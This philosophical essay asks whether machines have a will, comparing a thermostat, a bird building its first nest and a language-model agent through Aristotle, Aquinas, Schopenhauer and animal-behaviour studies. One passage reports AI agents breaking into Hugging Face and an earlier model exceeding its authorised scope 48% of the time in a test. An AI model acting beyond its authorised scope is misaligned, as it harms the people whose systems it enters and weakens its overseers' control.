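# Whether a machine can have a will: choice, purpose and the difference between agents and goal-directed mechanisms

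## What does it mean to ask whether a machine has a will?

In philosophy, the will is the capacity to settle on an end and act to bring it about. Philosophers have written mostly about the human will, and above all about whether it is free. Machines came into the discussion late. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List (2025) found plenty of debate about whether AI systems could have feelings or count as moral agents, but very little about whether they could have free will. People say every day that a program "wants" a password or "decided" to delete a file. Whether this is literally true or only a handy shorthand depends a good deal on what "will" means, since some senses of the word are broad enough to include plants and others are narrow enough to exclude some human beings.

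### Three cases

A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps a room close to that temperature, even when a window is open or the night is cold. In an old-fashioned model, a strip of two metals bends as the air cools and closes an electrical contact, which turns on the heating. As the air warms, the strip straightens and breaks the contact. It is doubtful whether the thermostat has any purpose. A person chose the 20 degrees, and an engineer can describe everything that happens afterwards in terms of metal and current.

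A female blue tit builds her nest alone, mainly from moss and dried grass, and lines it with insulating fur and feathers (Chapman, Edwards and colleagues, 2026, *The role of personal reproductive experience on nest building*). The nest keeps eggs and chicks at a temperature at which they can develop, and it can hide them from predators. Chapman and colleagues found that wild blue tits alter their nests after a breeding season, but a female building her first nest has no broods of her own to learn from. Charles Darwin held that inexperienced birds build about as well on their first attempt as experienced ones do, according to *From neurons to nests*, an article on the neuroscience of nest building, which also notes how little is known about how birds do it. The first-time builder produces a sound nest, but it is doubtful whether she has the eggs in mind, or the nest, or nothing beyond the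 next piece of moss.

The last case is a language-model agent, meaning a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that runs in a loop with tools, memory and a task. Suppose a user asks one to book a meeting next week at an hour when four colleagues are free. The agent reads their calendars, finds no hour that suits everyone, asks one colleague whether an appointment could move, and then puts the meeting in all four calendars for Thursday at ten. This case raises more doubts than the thermostat does: whether the meeting was ever the agent's end or only the user's, whether booking Thursday rather than Tuesday was a choice, and whether anything acted at all.

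### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. After "The meeting is on", the model might give "Thursday" a probability of 0.3, "Tuesday" 0.2 and "purple" almost nothing. The software draws one of these and adds it to the text. It then runs the function again on the longer text, and repeats this cycle until the answer is complete (Rehak 2025, *AI Narrative Breakdown*).

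Training sets the values of the parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text over an enormous body of writing, and after each prediction a procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next piece slightly more probable. The resulting program continues text much as people would, including text in which people pursue goals.

A further stage uses reward. For example, the model might make sixteen attempts at writing code that sorts a list. An automatic test gives each attempt a 1 if it works and a 0 if it fails, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the successful ones more probable. Over many tasks, this raises the average reward. Human ratings can replace the automatic test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology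 Review, notes that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show.

The word "reward" can mislead, because it names a number that the training procedure uses to change the model. A model trained this way need not want that number, or contain any state that represents it, just as a bird shaped by natural selection need not want descendants.

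On its own, the model only produces text. To make an agent, developers surround it with ordinary software and put the task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a calendar, into its input. When the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, such as one to read a colleague's calendar, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then computes its next output from the longer text. The loop runs until the model outputs a message that the task is done or the software reaches a limit. Notes in a file can serve as memory when the text grows too long. Like a thermostat, the agent changes its surroundings through its outputs and receives the results as input.

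As of late 2026, such agents do a good deal of office and technical work. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar and do research on the web. For harder work inside the company, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents working on their own completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models.

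These are a company's estimates about its own products. The news site Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers hand over. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

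Who had the ideas matters at least as much to the question of will. According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they thought central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 18 November, some of them described working ideas out in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found a similar gap in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November. When models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. This is evidence that the models had weak judgement about what is worth doing, but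 it leaves open whether they had aims by which to judge.

People set the agent's task, then, but they often do not set the means. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes outside its authorised scope. OpenAI reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The earlier model's result is more relevant here because the model was pursuing something through steps nobody had asked it to take.

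### Four senses of "will"

People use the word "will" for at least four different capacities. The division below is provisional and does not follow any single philosopher. The later sections use its terms.

1. Blind striving. A system tends towards an end that nothing inside it represents, as roots grow towards water. This comes closest to the will that the nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer saw throughout nature.
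2. Acting from a represented goal. Some state inside the system stands for an outcome and helps to cause the behaviour that brings the outcome about. Someone who walks to the kitchen for a glass of water has such a state.
3. Choosing for reasons. The system settles on one of several options because of how they compare by its own aims. A traveller takes the train because it is faster than the bus and she wants to be early.
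4. Governing one's own motives. The system has desires about its own desires and can act on them. A smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes throws away the packet.

An answer in one sense does not settle the question in another, and the three cases are hard to classify. If the position of the thermostat's dial stands for 20 degrees, the thermostat acts from a represented goal, which will strike many people as absurd. Anyone who denies that it stands for 20 degrees has to say what more a representation needs. The blue tit could be striving blindly, with each finished stage of the nest setting off the movements for the next. She could also have some inner standard for a finished nest and work towards that, without any idea of eggs. She would then have a represented goal, but it would differ from the purpose her nest serves.

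Read literally, the definition of a represented goal fits the language-model agent better than it fits the bird. The agent's input contains a sentence about a meeting, and that sentence helps to cause the booking. But the user wrote the sentence, and it may have meaning only because people gave it one. The phrase "by its own aims" raises the same problem for the definition of choosing. The agent compared Tuesday with Thursday, but the two sides dispute whether it had any aims of its own to compare them by. Nothing in the three cases, as described, suggests that any of the three governs its own motives.

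### Intelligence, consciousness, freedom and blame

Will and intelligence can occur separately. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on deception in language models, describes bacteria and the Venus flytrap, whose behaviour serves biological objectives and depends on an internal state that their surroundings do not fully determine. The paper counts this as agency, although a flytrap is not intelligent. Conversely, a language model without tools can answer a hard examination question and then do nothing until the next one arrives. The paper suggests that an engineered system may need to learn through contact with the physical world before it has this kind of agency, and grants that even such contact might not give the system an objective of its own.

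Consciousness means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to feel pain or see the colour red. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, draw on psychological work which finds that people judge other minds along two dimensions, agency (planning, self-control) and experience (pain, hunger), so someone can attribute agency to a system without attributing experience to it. A chess program seems to be an example, since it persistently defends its queen but hardly anyone thinks that losing the queen hurts it. In a 2020 survey that Freire and colleagues cite, about 3% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. AI researchers in a later survey gave a median probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed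 in 2024, and 70% that they would exist by 2100. If a will requires consciousness, which is disputed, present machines probably lack one.

Free will is the kind of control over one's choices that many people think moral responsibility requires. A man who compulsively washes his hands has a goal and acts on it. List would still deny that the man acts freely, because List thinks a free agent must also have alternatives and control over what it does.

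Something can have a good deal of will without being responsible for what it does. A dog that takes the longer path to avoid a rival may well be choosing, but we don't hold it legally responsible. List's example is a sleepwalker, whose movements may be quite well organised but whom judges do not treat like someone who planned a crime. Conversely, List quotes Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who argued in 2004 that something can be a moral agent without free will or mental states. A language model can give sensible moral advice without being answerable for anything. Freire and colleagues call the ability to weigh moral considerations "moral competence", and reserve "moral agency" for acting on moral reasons and bearing responsibility for it.

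### Tool or actor?

Rehak, of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, thinks that people who speak of AI systems as acting or deciding mistake tools for actors. He defines agency as requiring an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. He argues that AI systems get their goals from outside and run deterministically, and that ChatGPT's answers vary because developers built in a random element. When a system fails at its purpose, its makers adjust it as they would any other tool. He objects to the term "autonomous driving" on similar grounds. Engineers used "autonomous" for machines that had some latitude in their methods but got their goals and rules from people, so he considers "automated driving" the honest name. He also worries that talk of machine agents draws attention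 away from the companies and authorities that deploy the machines for their own purposes.

Much of this applies to the agents of late 2026, since a more capable agent still gets its task from somebody. The claim about internal representation is weaker. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and altering that representation changed the model's behaviour. Rehak's flat denial therefore goes too far, although representing a board is not the same as representing a goal. He also includes consciousness and responsibility in his definition of agency. Someone who separates them from agency can agree with him that a machine bears no blame and still ask whether it acts.

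List holds that good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent are reasons to count it as one. He follows Daniel Dennett, who used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by crediting it with beliefs and desires. List does not think a computer's mindless parts rule out agency, because people are made of mindless parts too. He quotes Dennett on human cells: "We are each made of mindless robots and nothing else". List does not claim that any present system passes his test. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues similarly about future systems that several widely accepted criteria of free agency describe what a system can do, whatever it is made of, and that a machine that met them could be a genuine agent in a different physical medium.

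The obvious objection to this approach is that people see agents where there are none. Viewers of a film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel saw pursuit and fear in the movements of triangles and circles. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that turned users' words back into questions, and he was astonished when people credited it with empathy. Freire and colleagues suspect that the fluency of newer models may strengthen the effect, and they find no strong evidence that present systems have intentions in the full sense. They use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence but whose objectives remain grounded in human design and use.

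Rehak and List are partly answering different questions. Rehak asks where the goal came from and who must answer for the result, and for the meeting, the answer to both is plainly some person or company. List asks what explains the behaviour. Nobody could follow the agent's billions of multiplications, so the best way to predict what it will do when Thursday becomes unavailable is to ask what would get the meeting booked. One can also predict the thermostat by asking what would bring the room back to 20 degrees, but there the metal strip explains everything just as well.

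## Does a bird building its first nest have a will?

Philosophers had debated nest-building for more than two thousand years before thermostats entered the discussion. A bird building her first nest is a useful case because she cannot be guided by a memory of what a nest is for. The philosophers below all accept that she does not deliberate, but they disagree about what follows from that.

### Aristotle's swallow

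In *Physics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued against people who attributed the useful features of living things to chance. One of them, Empedocles, had imagined that nature at first produced all sorts of creatures, including oxen with human faces, and that the badly made ones did not survive.

Aristotle's reply starts from human craft. A builder takes each step for the sake of the next, and all of them for the sake of the finished house. Aristotle holds that if a house grew by nature, it would come about through the same steps in the same order. Since earlier steps relate to later ones in the same way in both cases, nature's steps are for an end if the builder's are. He thinks this is plainest in animals, because they make things "neither by art nor after inquiry or deliberation", yet the swallow builds its nest and the spider its web for an end. He then extends the point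 to plants, which grow leaves to shade their fruit and send their roots down for food.

Aristotle has two further arguments. The first is that chance is the wrong explanation for things that come out the same way always or nearly always. We call it chance when a stranger happens to turn up, pays a ransom and leaves, exactly as if he had come for that purpose, but such things don't happen regularly. The second is that mistakes imply a purpose. A doctor can pour out the wrong dose only because he was trying to do something, and Aristotle treats deformed animals as failures of the same kind. The possibility of failure is a useful mark of purpose because it distinguishes a nest, which has failed if it drops its eggs on the ground, from a cloud, which has no right or wrong shape.

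Aristotle holds that a bird can have a purpose without ever deliberating. He calls the contrary view absurd, because "Art does not deliberate" either. *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas* (Barnes, 2012) describes the medieval illustration of this remark, in which a trained scribe forms each letter for a purpose without pondering how, and deliberates only where his skill runs out. Aristotle also says that if wood contained the art of shipbuilding, ships would come about by nature just as they now come about by craft.

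This answers the objection, since anyone who has tied a shoelace while talking knows that purposeful movement doesn't require deliberation. But it doesn't show that the swallow has a purpose. We are confident that the scribe's unthinking strokes serve an end of his because he sat down to write to somebody and would stop if the paper caught fire. Nobody has shown anything similar for the swallow, so the conclusion about her depends entirely on the comparison between building and growing, which considers only chance and purpose as explanations. Natural selection is another. Birds whose inherited tendencies produced poor nests left fewer young, so nests now nearly always come out right even though nothing aimed at that result. Some philosophers would reply that selection itself gives the nest a purpose, which would make Aristotle's conclusion true even though his argument for it is faulty.

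Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only purpose in nature, not will, since it applies to roots as well as swallows, and roots don't decide anything. Aristotle did not claim otherwise. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he gives children and the lower animals a share in voluntary action but not in choice. In his treatise on how animals move, he describes an animal that wants to drink, perceives something to drink, and drinks at once, with desire taking the place of reflection. He compares such movements to those of automatic puppets, in which one tiny movement releases levers and strings that set off the rest.

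Unlike a root, the swallow wants and perceives things, and her wants move her to act. She could be acting from a represented goal, at least when she seeks water or mud, but it does not follow that she has any goal concerning eggs.

One of Aristotle's own reports fits poorly with the puppet comparison. In *The History of Animals*, he praises the swallow's intelligence in building its nest. It mixes mud with chaff as people do, and when it runs short of mud, it wets its feathers and rolls in dry dust. It also fits the nest to its own size. He does not say who saw this, and ancient natural history is not always reliable. If the report is true, though, the swallow changes its method when the usual one fails and still ends up with mud, whereas a puppet with a broken string would stop.

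### Aquinas on arrows and clocks

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who wrote a commentary on Aristotle's *Physics*, accepted that nature acts for ends, but he asked how much of the purpose is in the animal. In *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, he says that a voluntary act must start from within the agent and that the agent must have some knowledge of the end.

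This knowledge can be perfect or imperfect. An agent with perfect knowledge is aware of the thing it is after, knows it as an end, and understands how the means lead to it. Imperfect knowledge includes only the first of these. Someone who wants bread on Saturday buys flour on Friday, and if the shop has run out she may buy a loaf instead, because she knows what the flour was for. A hen that sees grain and goes to it has recognized something good, through her senses and what Aquinas calls a natural estimative power, but she has not considered it as a goal that she could reach in different ways or leave alone.

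On Aquinas's account, a nesting bird has no will, because he reserves that word for rational appetite, meaning desire that follows reason. He does count the bird's act as voluntary in an imperfect sense, but he holds that praise and blame belong only to acts that are voluntary in the perfect sense.

A bird building her first nest fits this scheme less easily than the hen does. Even imperfect knowledge of an end requires apprehending it in some way, and she has moss in front of her but has not yet laid any eggs. Either her end is something more immediate than eggs, such as moss in the right place, or the eggs are an end of her behaviour that she does not apprehend at all.

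A few questions later in *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas offers a way to describe the second possibility. He says that to intend is to tend towards something, which applies both to whatever directs a movement and to whatever is moved. An archer intends the target by aiming at it, while the arrow "intends" it only because the archer sent it there. Aquinas holds that animals intend their ends as the arrow does, because directing a movement towards an end takes reason. In his account, God moves them through natural instinct, and they do not think the movement can gain them the end.

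The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a bird wants moss, while an arrow has no inclination of its own towards a target. Aquinas's account allows for this difference. Barnes explains that for Aquinas natural things move by an inner principle, whereas an artefact, as an artefact, has its end only from outside. An iron knife falls because it is iron, but it is for cutting because a smith shaped it for that. On this view, God directs natural things by giving them their own inner principles, so the bird's desire is her own even though the plan it serves is God's.

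Aquinas also denies that animals choose. Choosing means taking one thing in preference to another, so the chooser must have more than one thing open to it. He says the human will is fixed on the good in general but not on any particular good, whereas an animal's appetite is fixed on particular things. He raises apparent counterexamples himself, such as a sheep that eats one kind of grass and refuses another. He answers that the sheep's appetite inclines only to that grass, just as fire goes up rather than down without choosing to.

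His other case is harder. A hound chasing a stag comes to a place where the stag could have taken any of three roads. It sniffs at two of them, finds nothing, and runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had worked out that the stag must have gone that way. Aquinas replies that an arrow also flies straight as though it had reason to guide it, and that clocks and all the other machines people make show the same orderliness, which comes from their maker's reason. He thinks natural things are products of God's art as clocks are products of ours, so the hound's cleverness is evidence of God's reason and not of the hound's.

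An order put there by a maker cannot be enough on its own to show that the hound does not reason, because Aquinas believed that God made human beings too, and he thought that they do reason. He needs another difference between animals and people, and at the end of the same reply he says that all animals that share a nature "invariably act in the same way". His other great summary of doctrine, which appears in English as *Of God and His Creatures*, applies the point to nests. All swallows build their nests alike and all spiders build their webs alike, and Aquinas infers from this that animals neither understand nor reason.

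Aquinas's premise that birds of one species all build alike can be checked by observation. Aristotle's report of a swallow rolling in dust counts against it, as do the wild blue tits that Chapman and colleagues watched, which altered their nests after a breeding season. Modern experiments on nest building test the premise more directly. If birds of one species build differently depending on their experience, Aquinas loses the evidence he relied on.

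The inference would be weak even if every nest were identical. Nearly all adults who add seven and five get twelve, because they understand addition. Variation by itself also proves little, since no two snowflakes are alike. Variation is more telling when it serves the end, so that an animal takes different steps in different circumstances and reaches the same result.

Aquinas makes a better argument in *Whether there is free choice in beasts*, from his disputed questions on truth, where he traces freedom to the ability to judge one's own judgement. A sheep that sees a wolf judges it dangerous and flees. It cannot ask whether the judgement was sound, because it does not know the reasons for it. Aquinas grants animals "something like a conditional freedom", because they act if they judge they should and refrain if they do not, but the judgement itself is not in their power.

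In the same discussion, Aquinas weakens the claim about uniformity by admitting that animals remember favours and blows and learn to obey a trainer. Two dogs with different masters will then behave differently, so "all act alike" has to mean that dogs with the same nature and the same past act alike. A survey of nests could never establish that, because it is a claim about whether the animal could have done anything else, which is a different dispute. Judging one's own judgement comes close to governing one's own motives, the most demanding of the four senses of "will". A bird could lack that ability and still act from a represented goal.

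### Schopenhauer's blind will

In *The World as Will and Presentation* (1818), better known in English as *The World as Will and Representation*, the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer takes it as obvious that a will is at work in the bird and infers that a will does not need to grasp its end. Aquinas, by contrast, reasons that she has no will in the proper sense because she does not grasp the end.

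Schopenhauer's examples are animals doing something for the first time. A one-year-old bird has no idea of the eggs for which it builds a nest, and a young spider has no idea of the prey for which it spins a web. A stag beetle larva gnaws a hole in wood where it will turn into an adult, and a male makes the hole twice as big as a female does, leaving room for horns it does not have yet. Each animal works towards a goal as definitely as if it knew what the goal was. Schopenhauer accepts that animals know things, but he calls this activity blind because their knowledge accompanies it without directing it.

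The examples support only a more modest claim, that an animal can want the means without any idea of what they finally serve. A bricklayer may not know that the wall he is building belongs to a hospital, but he knows that he is building a wall. The bird may likewise be working to an inner standard for the nest.

Eduard von Hartmann, a German philosopher who wrote about half a century later, took roughly this position. In a chapter that Butler translated into English in *Unconscious Memory*, Hartmann defined instinct as action that pursues a purpose the animal does not consciously perceive. He thought the bird wills the means consciously and the end unconsciously. He argued that no mere mechanism could explain this, because instinct adapts to circumstances. Small exotic birds in heated aviaries hardly sit on their eggs. When the naturalist François Huber prevented his bees from building downwards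 as usual, they built upwards, and then sideways. Hartmann thought a mechanism would need a separate part for every such variation, like a piano with a string for every note. He found it inconceivable that a mechanism could make a bird sit whenever the temperature fell below a certain point.

A thermostat is just such a mechanism. It needs one rule, with the temperature as input, and no row of strings. Hartmann's cases are good evidence that instinct is more than a fixed sequence of movements, but they are poor evidence for an unconscious purpose.

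Schopenhauer used the bird to support a much larger claim than Hartmann did. His argument begins with the human body, which each of us knows in two ways. A woman can see her arm rise as she sees any other object move, and she also knows the movement from within, as her willing it. Schopenhauer assumes that other things have an inner side too, and he thinks it can only be will, because we know of nothing apart from will and presentation (the way things appear to a subject). He then uses instinct to extend will beyond human action. If a will can build a nest without knowledge to direct it, it can also form a snail's shell, digest a meal or push sap up a stem.

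To get from there to stones he distinguishes three ways of setting a thing in motion:

- A motive works through knowledge, as when an animal sees food and goes to it.
- A stimulus works without knowledge, and its strength does not match the strength of its effect. Plants respond to stimuli, and a slight increase can make them respond much more strongly or cancel the response.
- A cause in the narrow sense undergoes as much change as it produces, as when one ball strikes another.

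He holds that the force that responds in each case is will, which turns the magnet to the north and draws the stone to the earth. But he says it would be crazy to credit the stone with a motive. He calls both the stone's striving and a person's decision "will", just as we call both the first light of dawn and the light of noon "sunlight".

If everything has a will, as Schopenhauer holds, we learn nothing about the bird from hearing that she has one, since the branch she builds on has one too. People use the word partly to distinguish someone who jumps from someone who falls, but he applies it to both.

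He could reply that he still distinguishes the two, but in different terms, since the jumper has a motive and the falling body has only a cause. In his system, human beings also differ from other animals because they can act on abstract motives, guided by reason. He also foresaw the objection that he had merely renamed force. He says that we form the idea of force by abstracting from what we observe, whereas we know will directly in ourselves, so explaining force as will explains the less familiar by the more familiar.

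The reply about motives is fair, but it makes his notion of "will" no longer useful for the present question, because knowledge alone now separates agents from mechanisms. That is close to what Aquinas thought. The reply about familiarity is less convincing. When someone reaches for a glass, part of what she knows from within is that she wants water and that the glass is there. Without the water, the glass and all the knowledge, it is hard to say what familiar thing remains to ascribe to a stone.

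### What these views imply for a machine

On Aristotle's view, a machine can have a purpose even if it does not deliberate. But he defines natural things as reaching their completion through an internal principle, and a thermostat does what it does because an engineer arranged it so. Its purpose therefore belongs to the engineer's art. A language-model agent is harder to classify. If training has made it good at arranging meetings, the skill is inside it, much as the art of shipbuilding would be inside Aristotle's imagined wood, and it applies that skill to calendars its developers have never seen. Anyone who denies that the agent has a purpose of its own has to argue that the origin of the skill matters. Even if the agent does have a purpose, that would not show that it makes choices, since Aristotle's swallow builds its nest for a purpose without choosing to.

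Aquinas wrote about machines himself. He used clocks as his model of a thing whose orderly movement comes from somebody else's reason, so he would deny both will and choice to the thermostat and the agent. His tests give a less clear result for the agent. It does better than his swallow on the test of uniformity, because two runs of the same task can end in different bookings, but some of that difference comes from the random draw of words, which is not deliberation. His account of perfect knowledge provides a more serious test. When the agent finds no free hour and asks a colleague to move an appointment, it appears to relate a means to an end. The hound appeared to do the same, and Aquinas was not persuaded. Anyone who follows him will want to know what inside the agent amounts to knowing the meeting as an end.

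For Schopenhauer, every machine has a will, but only in the sense that its screws have one. He says that tools express their maker's will, while an animal's body expresses the animal's own. A thermostat's design would then express the engineer's will, and the thermostat would have no will of its own beyond the blind striving of its metal. To have a will in the familiar sense, a machine would need motives, and therefore presentations, which he thought only animals had. That restriction is less obvious now than it was in 1818, given the model that formed an inner representation of an Othello board. Schopenhauer would probably reply that a presentation exists only for a subject, and ask who the subject is in the model's case.

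## How rigid is instinct, and how is a goal told from a habit?

Instinct is behaviour typical of a species that develops without the individual having to learn it from its results. Aquinas expected it to be uniform, while Hartmann thought it too adaptable to be mechanical. Biologists have since interrupted animals during instinctive behaviour to see what they do next. If an animal carries on when its behaviour no longer achieves anything, we have some reason to doubt that an idea of the result was guiding it.

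### The goose and the missing egg

When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches her neck towards it. Once the underside of her beak touches the egg, she slowly draws her neck in, rolling the egg towards the nest. She also moves her beak left and right to keep the egg from rolling off to one side. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of the modern study of animal behaviour, described the movement in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). According to the textbook chapter *Konrad Lorenz*, Lorenz found that if he took the egg away while the goose was reaching for it, she still went through the whole retrieval without it.

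The sight of the egg starts the pull, but the pull continues without it. The title of the 1938 paper distinguishes this kind of instinctive pattern from a taxis, a movement that a stimulus steers, such as the goose's sideways corrections.

A goose may carry on with the retrieving movement after losing the egg and still have some idea of getting it back. A tennis player who has begun a swing will often finish it even if the ball hits the net first, although she meant to hit the ball. The comparison is imperfect, because the goose pulls slowly and has time to stop. But when a real egg slips away from her, she returns to the nest, sees the egg outside and begins again. Over several attempts, her behaviour tends towards an end and adjusts to an obstacle. A simple rule could also produce this behaviour, since the sight of an egg outside the nest might set off a retrieval every time, even if nothing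 in the goose represents an egg back in the nest.

### The wasp that repeats herself

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* stocks a burrow with paralysed crickets for her young to eat. She leaves each cricket at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote that if somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. On one occasion, he wrote, she did this forty times. Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and computers, coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett, who quoted Wooldridge's passage several times, used the word to describe the fear that human beings are sphexish too, only less obviously.

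*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published his observations in 1879. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and every wasp he tested in that colony behaved the same way. In a second colony, after two or three trials, one wasp seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. At a third site, the wasps behaved like those in the first colony. Fabre, who opposed Darwin and believed that God had fixed each species' instincts, treated the wasps that changed their behaviour as exceptions.

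Other writers dropped the exceptions when they retold the story. Keijzer thinks Wooldridge took it from *The Science of Life* (1931), a popular work by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. In one paragraph, that book reported both Fabre's forty trials and the different result that the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham got. Their wasp went back inside after each of the first four removals and then took her grasshopper straight in. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story hard for readers to check.

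Later studies also found mixed behaviour. In the 1930s and 1940s the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends got up to twenty repeats from a related species before the wasps changed what they did. Walter Teschner (1959) got no more than three or four from another species. Jane Brockmann published the largest test that Keijzer describes in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different positions around the burrow, in random order. Twelve wasps went back inside all fifteen times, ten broke the loop by dragging the prey in from where she had put it, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

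There are practical reasons for going back into the burrow. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round, so a wasp that skipped it would have to learn a new way of entering. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. One of Teschner's wasps had a burrow on a steep slope, where her caterpillar kept sliding down on its own. After six failures she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, hauled it above the hole, and braked it with her legs while she turned.

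The cricket test is weaker evidence than either side has supposed. A wasp that keeps inspecting may be doing something useful, like a pilot who repeats a checklist after an interruption. A wasp that stops inspecting need not have thought of a better plan, since many responses weaken with repetition. Another finding by Baerends is more informative. His wasps kept several nests at once and visited each without prey before bringing more. By changing the contents of artificial plaster nests, he showed that a single visit affected how many caterpillars a wasp brought for the rest of that day and even the next. Something in the wasp must have carried information about that nest in the meantime, which a chain of movements in which each triggers the next could not have done. But the wasp may have represented the state of the nest without representing any goal for it.

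### Do birds of one species build alike?

Nests allow a more direct test of Aquinas's claim that all swallows build alike. Susan Healy of the University of St Andrews has run many of the experiments with colleagues including Lauren Guillette and Alexis Breen. They usually study the zebra finch, a small Australian bird that builds readily in captivity. The male chooses the nest material.

In *Physical cognition*, Bailey, Morgan and colleagues (2014) had 24 male birds with no breeding experience start a nest with a hundred pieces of string, which was stiff for some birds and more flexible for others. Each male then chose between the two kinds, and the experimenters counted his first ten choices. Males that had begun with flexible string picked the stiff kind 88% of the time, while males that had begun with stiff string showed no preference, picking it 49% of the time. After every male had built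 a complete nest, stiff string made up 89% of choices overall, whichever kind the bird had used.

The birds had good reason to prefer stiff string, since males using it needed about 470 pieces on average before their nest had a roof, compared with 800 for males using flexible string. This comparison included only fourteen nests. Males that had failed to raise chicks preferred stiff string as strongly as those that had succeeded, so they probably learned the preference from handling the material. Sons' preferences did not follow their fathers', so inheritance did not explain the differences between birds.

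Breeding success does affect which colour of string birds prefer, even though colour makes no difference to how string handles. *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition* (Healy, 2025) reports that some zebra finches were made to build with a colour they had initially disliked, and that they then preferred it if the nest produced live young. *Social learning in nest-building birds* found that males building for the first time copied the colour choices of birds they knew, but not those of strangers. A bird's first nest can therefore depend on experience, even though the bird has never raised a brood.

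Wild birds are harder to study, because nobody can assign them success or failure. Chapman and colleagues compared 111 blue tit nests with the same females' nests from the year before. They had expected females that had lost their whole brood to add more fur and feathers for insulation. Instead, they found that successful females were more likely to reduce the weight of this lining, while unsuccessful ones kept the weight about the same but tended to increase its share of the nest. Among the unsuccessful females, those that shifted furthest towards insulation raised more chicks the next year. Unsuccessful females also moved to a different nestbox more often than successful ones (71% against 46%), but this difference was on the edge of statistical significance, and moving did not improve their results.

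Chapman and colleagues infer that the birds learn which designs work. That may be right, but weather, food or a new mate could affect both the nest and the number of chicks that survive. Their study also found, awkwardly for this inference, that nests that held heat better had produced fewer chicks, possibly because growing chicks flatten a nest before anyone measures it. Other studies found more consistency than theirs did. House wrens, for example, lined the nest cup in much the same way from year to year.

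The clearest case of differences between groups comes from white-browed sparrow weavers, which live in family groups in the Kalahari Desert and build together. They weave grass into nests for breeding and separate U-shaped roosts for sleeping. Over two years, researchers studied nearly 450 of these structures (Michigan Public, *When birds build nests, they're also building a culture*, 2024) from 43 groups (University of St Andrews, *Avian architects*, 2024). Some groups built long tubes and others short ones, and the widths also differed. The resulting paper in *Science*, *Architectural traditions in the structures built by cooperative weaver birds* (2024), reports that these differences persisted from year to year, even between groups a few metres apart. Weather, body size, tree height and genetic relatedness did not explain them, and groups kept their styles after birds arrived from elsewhere.

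The researchers suspect that the birds pass a tradition to one another. Tello Ramos explains in *Avian architects* that they reached this idea by ruling out environmental and genetic explanations one by one, so it depends on their having thought of every such explanation. Healy told the University of Exeter that they don't yet know whether the birds copy or teach one another. A newcomer might also just add grass to what is already there, and so continue a long tube because it is already long.

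Aquinas's premise does not hold as a general rule about animals. None of these studies included swallows, but he used the swallow only as an example, and birds of at least three other species build differently depending on their experience or group. A looser version of the rule is still true. Blue tits line a mossy cup and sparrow weavers make grass tubes, and no amount of experience is known to make either build like the other.

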